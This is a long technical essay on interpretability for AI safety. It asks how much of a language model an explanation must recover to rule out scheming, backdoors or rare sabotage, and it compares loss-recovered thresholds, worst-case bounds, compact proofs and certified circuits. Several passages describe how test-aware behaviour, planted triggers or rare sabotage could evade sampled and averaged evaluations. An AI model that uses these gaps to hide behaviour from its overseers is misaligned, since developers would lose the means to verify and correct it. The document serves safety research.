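Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once. People already send them billions of queries a day, so 3 billion trials is comparable to a few days of use. The harder problem is that a model may behave differently in tests than in use, and the $3/n$ rule assumes that it doesn't. After Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% result, more tests of the same kind would have kept lowering the calculated bound even if the model behaved differently in use.

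Understanding the model's internals could provide evidence that testing does not. An explanation might give a structural reason for good behavior that holds whether or not the model classifies its input as a test. But the explanation would support an absence claim only if it covered the relevant structure.

### The case for a 99% bar

A claim that a behavior is absent has no rate to compare with the residual, so researchers have debated such claims mainly in terms of loss recovered. The fullest debate is *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong. The dialogue uses GPT-4 as its main example because it was then OpenAI's strongest model.

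Shlegeris noted that mean ablation is an easy baseline, since GPT-2 small already gets most of the way from it to GPT-4's performance. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score very highly without covering anything that makes it smarter than GPT-2. He thought explanations might need "many nines of reliability".

Greenblatt proposed expressing loss recovered as the training compute needed to reach the same loss, a measure Gao and colleagues later used for their SAE on GPT-4. By his estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% of the loss is only as good as GPT-3.5, even when the baseline already accounts for how often words and pairs of words occur. He worried that an explanation at 90% would cover only abilities that had never been a safety concern. He therefore arrived at a bar of about 99%, though he called this napkin math and said he should double-check the 98% figure.

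A simple scaling curve shows why the bar is so high. Suppose a model's loss is

$$L(f) = L_{\min} + 0.3\, f^{-0.15}$$

where $f$ is the compute as a fraction of what the developer actually used, and suppose the baseline loss is 5 nats above the model's. These numbers are illustrative.

| Compute needed to match the explanation | Rise in loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.005 | 99.9% |
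| 50% | 0.033 | 99.3% |
| 10% | 0.124 | 97.5% |
| 1% | 0.299 | 94.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.546 | 89.1% |

An explanation that recovers 94% of the loss does only as well as a model trained with a hundredth of the compute. The percentage an explanation must recover also rises as models improve, because each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less. On the same curve, for a model trained with 100 times more compute, a tenfold cut in compute would raise the loss by only 0.062 nats. An explanation that missed everything gained in that last tenfold increase would still recover 98.8%.

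Greenblatt had set a similar standard a few months earlier, in comments on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He wanted researchers to be able to explain 90% of the bits of optimization that training had applied to a randomly chosen part of a model, and to do so nearly every time. For a whole model, this roughly means that the explanation performs as well as a model trained with 90% of the compute. He estimated that this corresponds to "well above 99%" loss recovered, which fits the first row of the table.

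Well-known results look much less complete by this measure. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of curve detectors, parts of an image model that respond to curved lines, covered about 50% of the loss but probably well under 10% of the bits. He also expected a full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters to take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

Greenblatt added the condition that the missing bits must not be predictably more or less important than the bits explained. A planted backdoor would violate this condition. If all the danger is in the missing 10%, a score of 90% gives no more assurance than a much lower one.

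### Objections to the bar

Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but didn't accept that interpretability needs 99%. He thought most of the safety-relevant difference came from "a few crucial places" where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. If so, an explanation could cover those places while recovering much less than 98% overall. Greenblatt had already acknowledged that an explanation with a lower score might include abilities specific to GPT-4, but pointed out that the score alone isn't enough to tell whether it does. Nanda's objection therefore weakens the case for requiring 99%, but it doesn't make a lower score more reassuring.

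One way to find out is to measure something that only the stronger model can do. Shlegeris suggested adding an explanation derived from a large model to a small one, then checking whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large model's performance on a task where it had been far behind. In Greenblatt's example, GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation that solved 40% would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacks. Greenblatt and Shlegeris both expected this to be much harder than anything interpretability researchers had done.

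Nanda also objected that ablation is a clumsy test. Replacing activations with averages can disturb the scale of later computations, and if two attention heads partly cancel each other, removing either one has side effects. Some of the missing performance would then be damage from the test. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this, since an explanation that is wrong in some important way would also raise the loss. SAE errors were later found to do about as much harm as natural changes in activations of similar size, which supports Shlegeris's view, at least for SAEs. Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which might remove some of the side effects.

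Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned in the comments whether anyone could reach 99% with a simple explanation. With existing methods, a circuit that recovers 99% of the loss has to include a large fraction of the model. He guessed that this reflects real messiness in the models, so better methods wouldn't remove it. The researcher John Wentworth expected the opposite and blamed primitive methods. Shah was still optimistic about interpretability because he wasn't convinced that useful applications require 99%.

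Nanda thought that enumerative safety, the plan to list every feature in a model and confirm that none is deceptive, would need a higher figure, something like 99.9%, and he was fairly pessimistic about it. Shlegeris doubted that any single threshold exists. He wanted to know how much explaining a given share of the features should shift someone's belief that the model is safe.

This shift is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the model is safe with how probable it is if the model isn't. Suppose researchers would find a dangerous mechanism with probability $c$ if the model had one, and would never report one by mistake. If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is

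$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

With $c = 90\%$, the ratio is 10, which lowers a 10% suspicion to about 1.1%. With $c = 99\%$, the same 10% suspicion falls to about 0.1%.

But $c$ is a chance of detection, and loss recovered doesn't determine it. If an explanation recovers 99% of the loss, $c$ might still be near zero for a backdoor that never affects ordinary text. With the same loss recovered, $c$ could be much higher for a deceptive model that reasons about defection on many ordinary inputs.

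A comment on the dialogue describes a way to estimate $c$ more directly. If at least 1% of a scheming model's circuits differ recognizably from those of an honest model, examining several hundred random circuits should reveal the scheming. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free testing, so a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one suspicious circuit. If only one circuit in a million were suspicious, researchers would have to examine 3 million for the same chance. The method also requires researchers to be able to recognize a suspicious circuit.

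### Why a full explanation might not be enough

Greenblatt argued that even an explanation of 100% of a model might not rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. He imagined a huge program whose variables people can understand, and where changing any variable has roughly the expected effect. A reader could understand any single part and still miss scheming that arises from unforeseen interactions between parts. He made an exception for a program with a very clean overall organization, but thought a trained model was very unlikely to yield one.

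He therefore doubted that interpretability would ever give him a likelihood ratio above 10 against scheming, even if the field went well. Evidence for scheming seemed much easier to obtain. A successful method might, for instance, find inputs on which a model tries to take over.

Habryka proposed a more modest test, which is to put a model in a situation related to escaping human control, ask it an innocuous question, and check whether features for murder and deception activate. He accepted that this would miss most forms of deception. Shlegeris thought simply asking the model questions was more promising, and Greenblatt preferred to train a probe for deception. Their objections are about which method works best, and none of the methods needs a complete explanation.

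Charbel-Raphaël raised a related problem in a later review of his 2023 post. He expected that no deception feature would appear if researchers trained an SAE on a backdoored model using only text without the trigger. Even a complete list of features would not show which ones are dangerous, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. For example, a deception feature could just help the model understand a novel.

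Researchers can't easily measure how often their methods would miss a schemer, either. They could have one team build a scheming model and another look for the scheming, but Shlegeris described a dilemma in designing this test. If the builders may only use simple training methods, their model may be easier to catch than a real schemer. If they may use any method, they can optimize the model against the other team's tools, which may then fail even though they would have caught a natural schemer. Neither version of the test gives a trustworthy value of $c$.

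Nanda later reached a similar conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doesn't expect current research approaches to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He calls it "incredibly hard" to prove rigorously that a model has no deception circuits, because researchers who found none might have missed them. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, which defends the field, concedes that a full enumeration is probably prohibitively hard and expensive, but argues that interpretability could be useful without one.

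### Measured completeness and the pragmatic turn

Recent scores, such as the 92% to 97% for the Qwen3-8B SAEs, are below the bars from 2023. Even these scores overstate how much of a model people understand, because researchers usually replace the activations at only one place in the network. Errors would build up if they replaced them at every layer.

Explanations of what a component does have scored lower. Nanda's best example in 2023 was an attention head in GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. A description of its function recovered 77% of the head's effect on the loss across ordinary text, and a more specific description recovered 30% to 40%. For heads that continue repeated phrases, Shlegeris and Greenblatt estimated that a program following the textbook rule would recover only 10% to 20%.

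Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to slow progress of this kind by giving up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team thinks the error that SAEs leave "shows no signs of going away". Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, which suggests to the team that the error isn't just interference between overlapping features. The team spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores but found that it couldn't interpret the scores. A perfect score would be fantastic but unrealistic, and nobody knew what a slightly better imperfect score made possible. In its post, the team asks "What error do we need" but doesn't give a figure.

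The team now judges its methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a longer-term safety goal. One is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team considers near-complete reverse-engineering unnecessary for making advanced AI go well. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the field had anchored on narrow aims, such as understanding a model fully enough to "say for sure there's no deception there". He suggested investigating suspicious incidents instead. For example, if a model put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code, researchers could establish whether it did so deliberately or out of confusion.

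This is a shift from absence claims to evidence claims, and the team is right that evidence claims don't need completeness. But its success on proxy tasks doesn't show that a large residual is acceptable for absence or rate claims. The team describes a model as some structure that people can understand plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance, and it is willing to use strategies that "ignore/bound" the messy part. Ignoring that part is fine for an evidence claim, but a rate claim requires a bound on it.

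*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes proxy tasks, arguing that when researchers measure both understanding and practical results, they end up keeping methods that beat simpler techniques on a task, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. The post recommends that researchers commit to one aim or the other. Google DeepMind's team does allow tasks that test understanding, such as predicting the effect of a change before making it. These tests can show that an explanation is right about something, but not how much it leaves out.

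### What a safety case would have to state

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that relied on an explanation's completeness would have to specify the behavior, its highest acceptable rate, the evaluation distribution and the largest plausible $W$. Together these determine the largest tolerable residual.

Suppose a coding assistant completes 10 million tasks a year and its developer will accept an average of one act of sabotage a year. The highest acceptable rate is then one in 10 million tasks. If no task is more than 10 times as likely in deployment as in evaluation, then by Markov's inequality with $\delta = 5$, the mean KL divergence must be at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats per reply, or $5 \times 10^{-11}$ nats per token for replies of 1,000 tokens. An explanation with a mean of 0.1 nats per token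 would exceed that limit by a factor of 2 billion. The developer would also have to show that the explanation predicts sabotage at a rate much lower than one in 10 million.

Neither the 2023 dialogue nor Google DeepMind's post works out how large a residual a safety case can tolerate. The 98% and 99% figures come from comparing two models' general ability, so they don't correspond to a rate of sabotage or anything else.

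Interpretability could still contribute to a safety case as one safeguard among several. In the introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. Multiplying the two figures gives a detection rate of 81%, which would miss about one dangerous thought in five. Adding a second safeguard that misses one in ten would reduce the combined miss rate to about 2% if the two failed independently. Butler and Finelli criticized the same assumption in software engineering, where developers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Testing for independence at very low failure rates takes as many trials as testing the whole system.

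## Worst-case measures of an explanation

A worst-case measure scores an explanation by its largest error instead of its average error. If $D(x)$ is the difference between the model and the explanation on input $x$, such as the KL divergence, and $S$ is a set of inputs, the worst-case error is

$$\max_{x \in S} D(x)$$

This formula does not depend on how often an input occurs. If $S$ contains an input that occurs once in a trillion, an error on that input counts as much as the same error on every input. An input's error doesn't change when the input becomes more common, so a bound on the maximum also holds in deployment if $S$ contains every deployment input, but the Markov bound weakens by the factor $W$.

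The set $S$ could be a random sample, a specified region around known inputs, or every possible input. A larger set supports a stronger claim but makes the maximum harder to compute. Researchers have also taken a maximum over subsets of a circuit's components while still averaging over inputs.

Even taking the maximum divergence over all inputs does little to detect rare harmful outputs, because the model can give a harmful reply many times as often as the explanation predicts while the divergence stays tiny on every prompt.

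### Published circuits on their worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for inputs on which three published circuits behave least like the full model. Two of the circuits are in GPT-2, where one chooses between names and the other completes a range of years with a later year. The third is in a small four-layer transformer and predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

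For each task, they drew 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 corrupted inputs and ran the circuit on all one million combinations. On each run, every connection outside the circuit carried the value it takes on the corrupted input. They measured the KL divergence between the intact model's output and the circuit's. They then repeated the test on a million pairs with restrictions on which inputs could be paired, as in the original studies of the circuits.

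| Circuit | Mean KL, freely mixed | Maximum, freely mixed | Mean KL, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The freely mixed pairs are the paper's main result, but they make a weak case for worst-case measures because the means are already so bad that anyone who looked at them would have rejected the circuit. A mean of 5.15 nats corresponds to the circuit giving the model's preferred tokens about 1/170 of the probability the model gives them.

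Free mixing caused much of this. In the original tests of the name circuit, the corrupted sentence mentioned the same place and object as the ordinary one, so the ablation left that information intact. With free mixing, the ablation deleted it too. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this as a fair test of the published explanation because, according to that explanation, the circuit finds the right name without using the place or the object. But as Miller and colleagues showed, changing what the ablation deletes also changes what the circuit has to do.

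The matched pairs are better evidence. The name circuit's mean is 0.59 nats, and its maximum is 15 times as large. In one of the worst matched pairs, Jacob and Stephen are at a house, and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen" as the recipient, but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob".

Romantic objects are common among the name circuit's failures. A kiss or a necklace appears in six of the ten worst mixed pairs and seven of the ten worst matched pairs. The dataset's eight objects are equally likely, so these two should appear in about a quarter of the sentences. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but become active in romantic ones.

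This would be a harmless example of the kind of mechanism that worries safety researchers, but the evidence for it is weak. The worst mixed pair involved a basketball, and a single sentence about Erica and Justin accounts for four of the ten. Grouping all the mixed pairs by object does show especially large errors for kisses and necklaces, but some other objects also have large errors. Nobody has identified the dormant components. Also, an input that makes up a quarter of the dataset isn't rare, so a separate average for each object could have revealed the same problem.

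The other two circuits show why someone has to read the worst cases as well as measure them. Seven of the ten worst mixed pairs for the documentation circuit used the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the ordinary input didn't contain it, so something outside the circuit must carry parameter names to the output. The year-completion circuit's most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst mixed pairs. The divergence was large mainly because the ordinary input had a late year such as 1694, which allows few valid completions, while the corrupted input allowed almost any.

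### What a sampled maximum bounds

The largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. But a sample can give an upper bound on a percentile of the errors, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many inputs this takes.

To bound percentile $p$, choose a small margin $\epsilon$, draw $n$ independent inputs and sort their errors from smallest to largest. Then take the error at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$. It can fall below the true percentile only if at least that many of the sampled errors do. The chance that the bound holds is therefore

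$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,p) \le \lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1\big)$$

Bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence takes 1,049 inputs at a margin of 0.5 percentage points. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 inputs at a margin of 0.05 percentage points. The million mixed pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same 1,000 ordinary inputs. The researchers conservatively count them as 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% confidence in their bound on the 99th percentile.

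Safety claims concern much higher percentiles. The largest error in a sample of $n$ inputs bounds the highest percentile that the sample can support, because it is at least as large as percentile $p$ with probability $1-p^n$. Showing with 95% confidence that at most one input in a million has a larger error takes about 3 million inputs, which is the $3/n$ rule for failure-free testing. By this rule, the matched run supports the claim that the name circuit's error exceeds 8.83 nats on at most about three matched pairs in a million, but those pairs could have errors of any size.

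A search that modifies inputs to increase the error could find failures that random sampling would miss. Minimizing a tilted loss similarly pushes an explanation towards a low maximum error. One input with a high error shows that the explanation is wrong there, but a search that finds no such input doesn't guarantee that none exist, because it may have stopped at an input where small changes no longer increase the error.

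### Removing parts of the circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a different kind of worst-case test because a model's circuits can be redundant. If a model computes the same answer in two identical circuits and needs only one of them, an explanation that includes just one reproduces the output perfectly but misses half of the mechanism.

GPT-2 has some redundancy of this kind. When the researchers disabled all the attention heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to their circuit.

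They therefore proposed a completeness criterion. Let $F$ be the average gap between the raw scores for the right and wrong names. For every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the full model $M$ should leave them with similar performance:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small}$$

In the case of the two identical circuits, $K$ could be the whole known circuit. Removing it leaves nothing in the explanation, but the model still works.

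The number of subsets doubles with each component, so the researchers could not check them all. The differences were small when they removed ten random subsets or whole classes of heads, so the circuit seemed complete. They then ran a greedy search, which builds up $K$ one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible. It found a difference of 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's gap of 3.56. A simplified version of the circuit, without the backup heads, failed the easier tests but had a similarly large difference under greedy search.

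Random sampling missed a large failure here even though the search space was just the parts of one small circuit. Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret the subsets that the greedy search found, which mixed heads from several classes.

This criterion takes the worst case over components, but $F$ is still an average over prompts. The criterion can expose a backup that stays idle until another component fails. Removing components on ordinary prompts would probably not reveal a backdoor, because it activates only when its trigger appears in the input.

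### Deviation from a trusted model

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, extend the maximum to every input in a specified set. They compare a model $f$ with a reference model $f_0$ that people already consider safe, such as an established credit score. The maximum deviation is

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$, the certification set, is meant to contain every input the model could conceivably receive. It includes very unlikely cases, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. To apply this to interpretability, an evaluator could use the explanation as the reference model.

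The maximum is easy to compute for some simple models. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and gives one output in each, so checking every pair of overlapping regions gives an exact comparison of two trees. For a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input variable, it's enough to find the extremes of each contribution. Large collections of trees are harder, but an algorithm can put upper and lower bounds on their deviation.

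Wei and colleagues leave methods designed for neural networks to future work. One of their results is also discouraging for comparisons between an unexplained network and a readable explanation. They study how quickly a search approaches the true maximum as it tests more inputs. The guaranteed speed improves if both models are interpretable in their sense, meaning that each divides into a few regions where its output changes smoothly. If only one is interpretable, the guarantee is no better than for two black boxes, because the other model's output might change abruptly anywhere.

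A large deviation is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is unsafe. In a simplified mortgage example comparing a newer model with a reference model, one extreme deviation occurred for applicants who had debts above 52% of income and had requested preapproval. The reference model gave them a low chance of approval, but the newer model counted the preapproval request strongly in their favor. An expert might well agree with the reference model. At the opposite extreme, the newer model may have been right, since it distinguished between applicants whom the reference model treated identically. If the reference is an explanation, a large deviation shows that the explanation is wrong on that input, but someone still has to check whether the model's behavior is dangerous.

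### Proofs of model performance

A proof can cover every input without testing each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest, so there are 16.8 million possible inputs.

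Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the model's weights and a written argument that this number can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The program uses the explanation to simplify the calculation. For everything the explanation leaves out, it uses the values that would lower the model's accuracy most. The researchers call this "pessimal ablation"; ordinary ablation uses zeros or averages instead.

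| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the models |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheaper bound on attention | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less compute than running every input. It works because if one of these models is right on certain simpler sequences built from the numbers in an input, it must be right on the input itself. The proofs that take less compute also use the researchers' finding that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

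*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. The method is like surprise accounting, but it produces two numbers in different units.

Even these proofs are only partly worst-case, because the accuracy they guarantee is an average over all inputs. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the interviewer asked Gross how such proofs would handle a small chance of a very bad event. He replied that a proof divides the inputs into cases and bounds the worst result in each one, so the cases can be weighted in any way. The same strategy could aim to show that no bad input exists, though the bounds might be much worse.

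The typical model is wrong on roughly 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, but the second proof leaves about 790,000 on which it can't exclude an error. If one of those were dangerous, the proof couldn't distinguish it from the others.

### Why shorter proofs give looser bounds

Shorter proofs save work by treating parts of the calculation separately, which can combine situations that never occur together. Suppose the model's margin of success is $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are three of the input numbers. Finding the lowest value of the sum requires checking all three numbers together. Minimizing $f$ and $g$ separately takes less computation, but the two minima may use different values of $y$. If they do, the resulting bound is lower than the true minimum, because $y$ has only one value in any real input.

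A better understanding of the model can recover some of the loss. If $g$ depends mainly on $y$ and hardly on $z$, the proof can move the average of $g$ over $z into the first term and take the worst case separately only for the small remainder. This change raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

Unstructured noise is harder to deal with. The attention scores in these models come from a product of several matrices. One pattern in that product, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. The rest looks almost random and contributes nothing useful. Multiplying the matrices out would show that the noise in the product is small, but the shortest proofs have to avoid that multiplication. Instead, they bound the noise in each matrix and assume the worst combination. The resulting error bound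 was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

If 10,000 independent errors are each plus or minus 0.001, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 10. In a deep network, each layer can amplify the worst-case error from the previous one.

Gross hasn't found a fundamental obstacle to scaling these proofs up. He suggests retraining networks to suppress noise, or rearranging them so that the lack of interference between some parts is systematic rather than accidental. He is also working on proofs from crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on the activations of several layers at once. The proof would treat the crosscoder as a complete explanation, then bound its errors and the interactions between each pair of features. The compute required would grow with the square of the number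 of features. A crosscoder with 16 million features, as many as the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, would have over 100 trillion pairs, each requiring about as much compute as a run of the model. As Gross describes it, the proof would also cover only a chosen dataset, so it wouldn't help with a trigger that the dataset doesn't contain.

### The objection to proofs

ARC funded the work by Gross and colleagues but doesn't expect proofs to scale to large networks, because a proof has to bound even the interactions unrelated to the behavior in question. Each one adds an error term, and these accumulate.

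One of ARC's examples is an image model in which an early neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron. It seems reasonable to conclude that the later neuron detects curves because the early one does. To prove it, someone would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers usually assume that none does unless they find one, and ARC thinks this is sensible.

ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the same type of model that Gross and colleagues studied. It follows roughly the same reasoning as their second proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs did.

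The objection is convincing about the resources that proofs require, but giving up proofs also gives up some protection. An attacker could plant a trigger phrase on which weak connections add up. A heuristic estimate that treats those connections as noise would miss this, but a valid proof has to allow for it. Allowing for such cases also makes proofs too loose to be useful on large networks.

As a compromise, Gross has suggested proving what one can about the structured parts of a network and using sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest. This might give much tighter bounds, but it would protect against an attacker only if nothing dangerous were hidden in the part that looks unstructured.

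### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can also prove a guarantee over a smaller set of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits whose outputs provably stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model's throughout a region around given inputs. For an image, the region contains every version in which the pixels change by no more than a small amount.

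They join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both, and run an existing verification program to calculate limits on how far the two outputs can differ. The search starts with the whole model and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the program can still certify that the outputs agree. For comparison, they run the same search with a check on sampled inputs instead.

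| Image task | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Time per sampled circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger. On handwritten digits, for example, they averaged about 16 neurons, compared with 13 for the sampled circuits. Most circuits that looked correct on samples therefore failed somewhere very close to those samples, and adding a few components fixed this.

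A second guarantee, about ablation, requires the circuit to work for every combination of values that the parts outside it can take as the input varies over a region, rather than with those parts fixed at zero or at their average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard. The guarantee addresses Miller and colleagues' complaint that a circuit's score depends on an arbitrary choice of ablation, although someone still has to choose the region.

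These results answer part of ARC's objection. A verifier can bound the incidental interactions in a small network over a small region, and the resulting circuits aren't excessively large. But the networks tested are small image classifiers like those used in verification competitions, and certifying one circuit took between three and 90 minutes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification techniques are limited for state-of-the-art models.

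Small regions are also less useful for text than for images. A slightly altered image is still a possible input, but text is made of discrete tokens, so a small region around a prompt's activations may contain no other real prompt's activations. Adding a trigger phrase to the prompt would usually move its activations far outside the region.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for certifying statements about transformer attention, such as which tokens receive the most attention, for all perturbations of an input within a set limit. Such a certificate shows that an observed attention pattern is stable near that input, but not that an explanation accounts for the model's output.

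*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. This makes the result more reproducible, and the certified circuits also generalized better to unfamiliar data. But the guarantee could make rare behavior harder to discover. If the permitted changes include adding a few examples with a trigger, those examples wouldn't alter a certified circuit.

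### What evaluators can certify now

Existing guarantees cover either all inputs to a toy model or a small region of inputs to a small network. Nobody has certified that an explanation of a large language model agrees with the model on every possible prompt. Evaluators can search for worst-case inputs to refute such an explanation, or sample inputs to bound how often its error exceeds a chosen threshold.

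A test based on a sampled maximum can be passed by a much less accurate explanation than a limit on the mean can. The coding assistant's developer would accept sabotage on one task in 10 million, and allowed for tasks being up to 10 times likelier in deployment than in evaluation. Large errors may then occur on at most one evaluation task in 100 million. The limit on the mean required an average KL divergence of at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats per reply. The sampled maximum requires the divergence to stay below 5 nats on each of about 300 million independent tasks. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, 5 nats is 0.005 nats per token. An explanation that is off by 0.1 nats per token would exceed this limit by a factor of 20, and the limit on the mean by a factor of 2 billion.

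Ordinary testing would take just as many tasks and would need a reliable way to recognize sabotage, while comparing the model with an explanation only requires detecting when they disagree. The developer would still have to establish that the explanation almost never predicts sabotage.

The looser limit can miss behavior that occurs only some of the time once triggered. With a divergence just under 5 nats, the model could sabotage a task with a probability of about 27% where the explanation predicts one in a billion. The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the 300 million tasks. If a trigger phrase never appears in those tasks, the sampled maximum can be small no matter how large the error on that phrase is.

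## Reweighted measures

A reweighted measure is still an average, but some inputs count for more than their frequency. If $D(x)$ is the error on input $x$ and $w(x)$ is its weight, the measure is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(x)\,D(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[w(x)]}$$

where both averages are over the evaluation distribution. Equal weights give the ordinary mean, and putting all the weight on the worst input gives the maximum. An evaluator can set the weights in advance or use a formula that derives them from the errors.

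### Setting the weights in advance

The simplest way to change the weights is to evaluate on different text. Suppose a model's one-in-a-million sabotage happens only in code that handles passwords, where it affects one token in a thousand. If such code makes up half of the evaluation text, the sabotage affects one token in 2,000. An error of 10 nats on those tokens then raises the mean loss by 0.005 nats, which lowers loss recovered by 0.1 percentage points if the baseline is 5 nats above the model. On the original text, the same drop would require an error of 5,000 nats. With the same spread of ordinary errors as before, the 10-nat error would be detectable in a sample of about 22,000 tokens, compared with 900 million on the original text.

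When errors are weighted by harm, giving an input 1,000 times the weight has the same effect on the mean as making it 1,000 times as common, but it doesn't add any examples to the sample. If sabotage tokens get a weight of a million and all other tokens a weight of one, the sabotage carries half of the total weight and raises the measure by 5 nats. But if a random sample contains no sabotage, the weighting doesn't change the measure. Drawing extra examples of the harmful case avoids this problem, and importance sampling uses the same idea to estimate rare probabilities.

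### Averaging the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the errors. If a behavior has frequency $p \le \alpha$ and its errors, each of size $\Delta$, are the largest, it contributes $p\Delta/\alpha$ to this average. The one-in-a-million behavior with an error of 10 nats contributes only 0.001 nats when $\alpha$ is 1%, but the full 10 nats when $\alpha$ is one in a million. To choose $\alpha$, the evaluator therefore needs to know roughly how rare the behavior is, but not what it is.

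Conditional value at risk also gives a tighter bound on mean error when deployment differs from evaluation. If no input is more than $W$ times as likely in deployment as in evaluation, the worst possible shift puts all the traffic on the $1/W$ of evaluation inputs with the highest error. The mean error in deployment therefore can't exceed the conditional value at risk with $\alpha = 1/W$. The earlier bound, $W$ times the mean error in evaluation, is never smaller than this. For example, if the KL divergence is 0.01 nats on every input and $W$ is 1,000, the earlier bound is 10 nats, but the conditional value at risk is 0.01 nats.

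### The tilted loss

The tilted loss has no sharp cutoff. It averages the exponentials of the errors and then takes a logarithm to return to the original units:

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t D(x)}\big]$$

As the tilt $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean, and as $t$ grows it approaches the maximum. If the explanation is perfect except on the rare behavior, the tilted loss is

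$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\big(1-p+p\,e^{t\Delta}\big)$$

The rare behavior begins to dominate when $p\,e^{t\Delta}$ reaches 1, which happens at

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\Delta}$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\Delta = 10$, this is $13.8/10$, or about 1.4 per nat.

| Tilt (per nat) | Tilted loss (nats) | Share of the weight on the rare behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.00001 | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.015% |
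| 1 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 1.4 | 0.56 | 55% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 99.8% |
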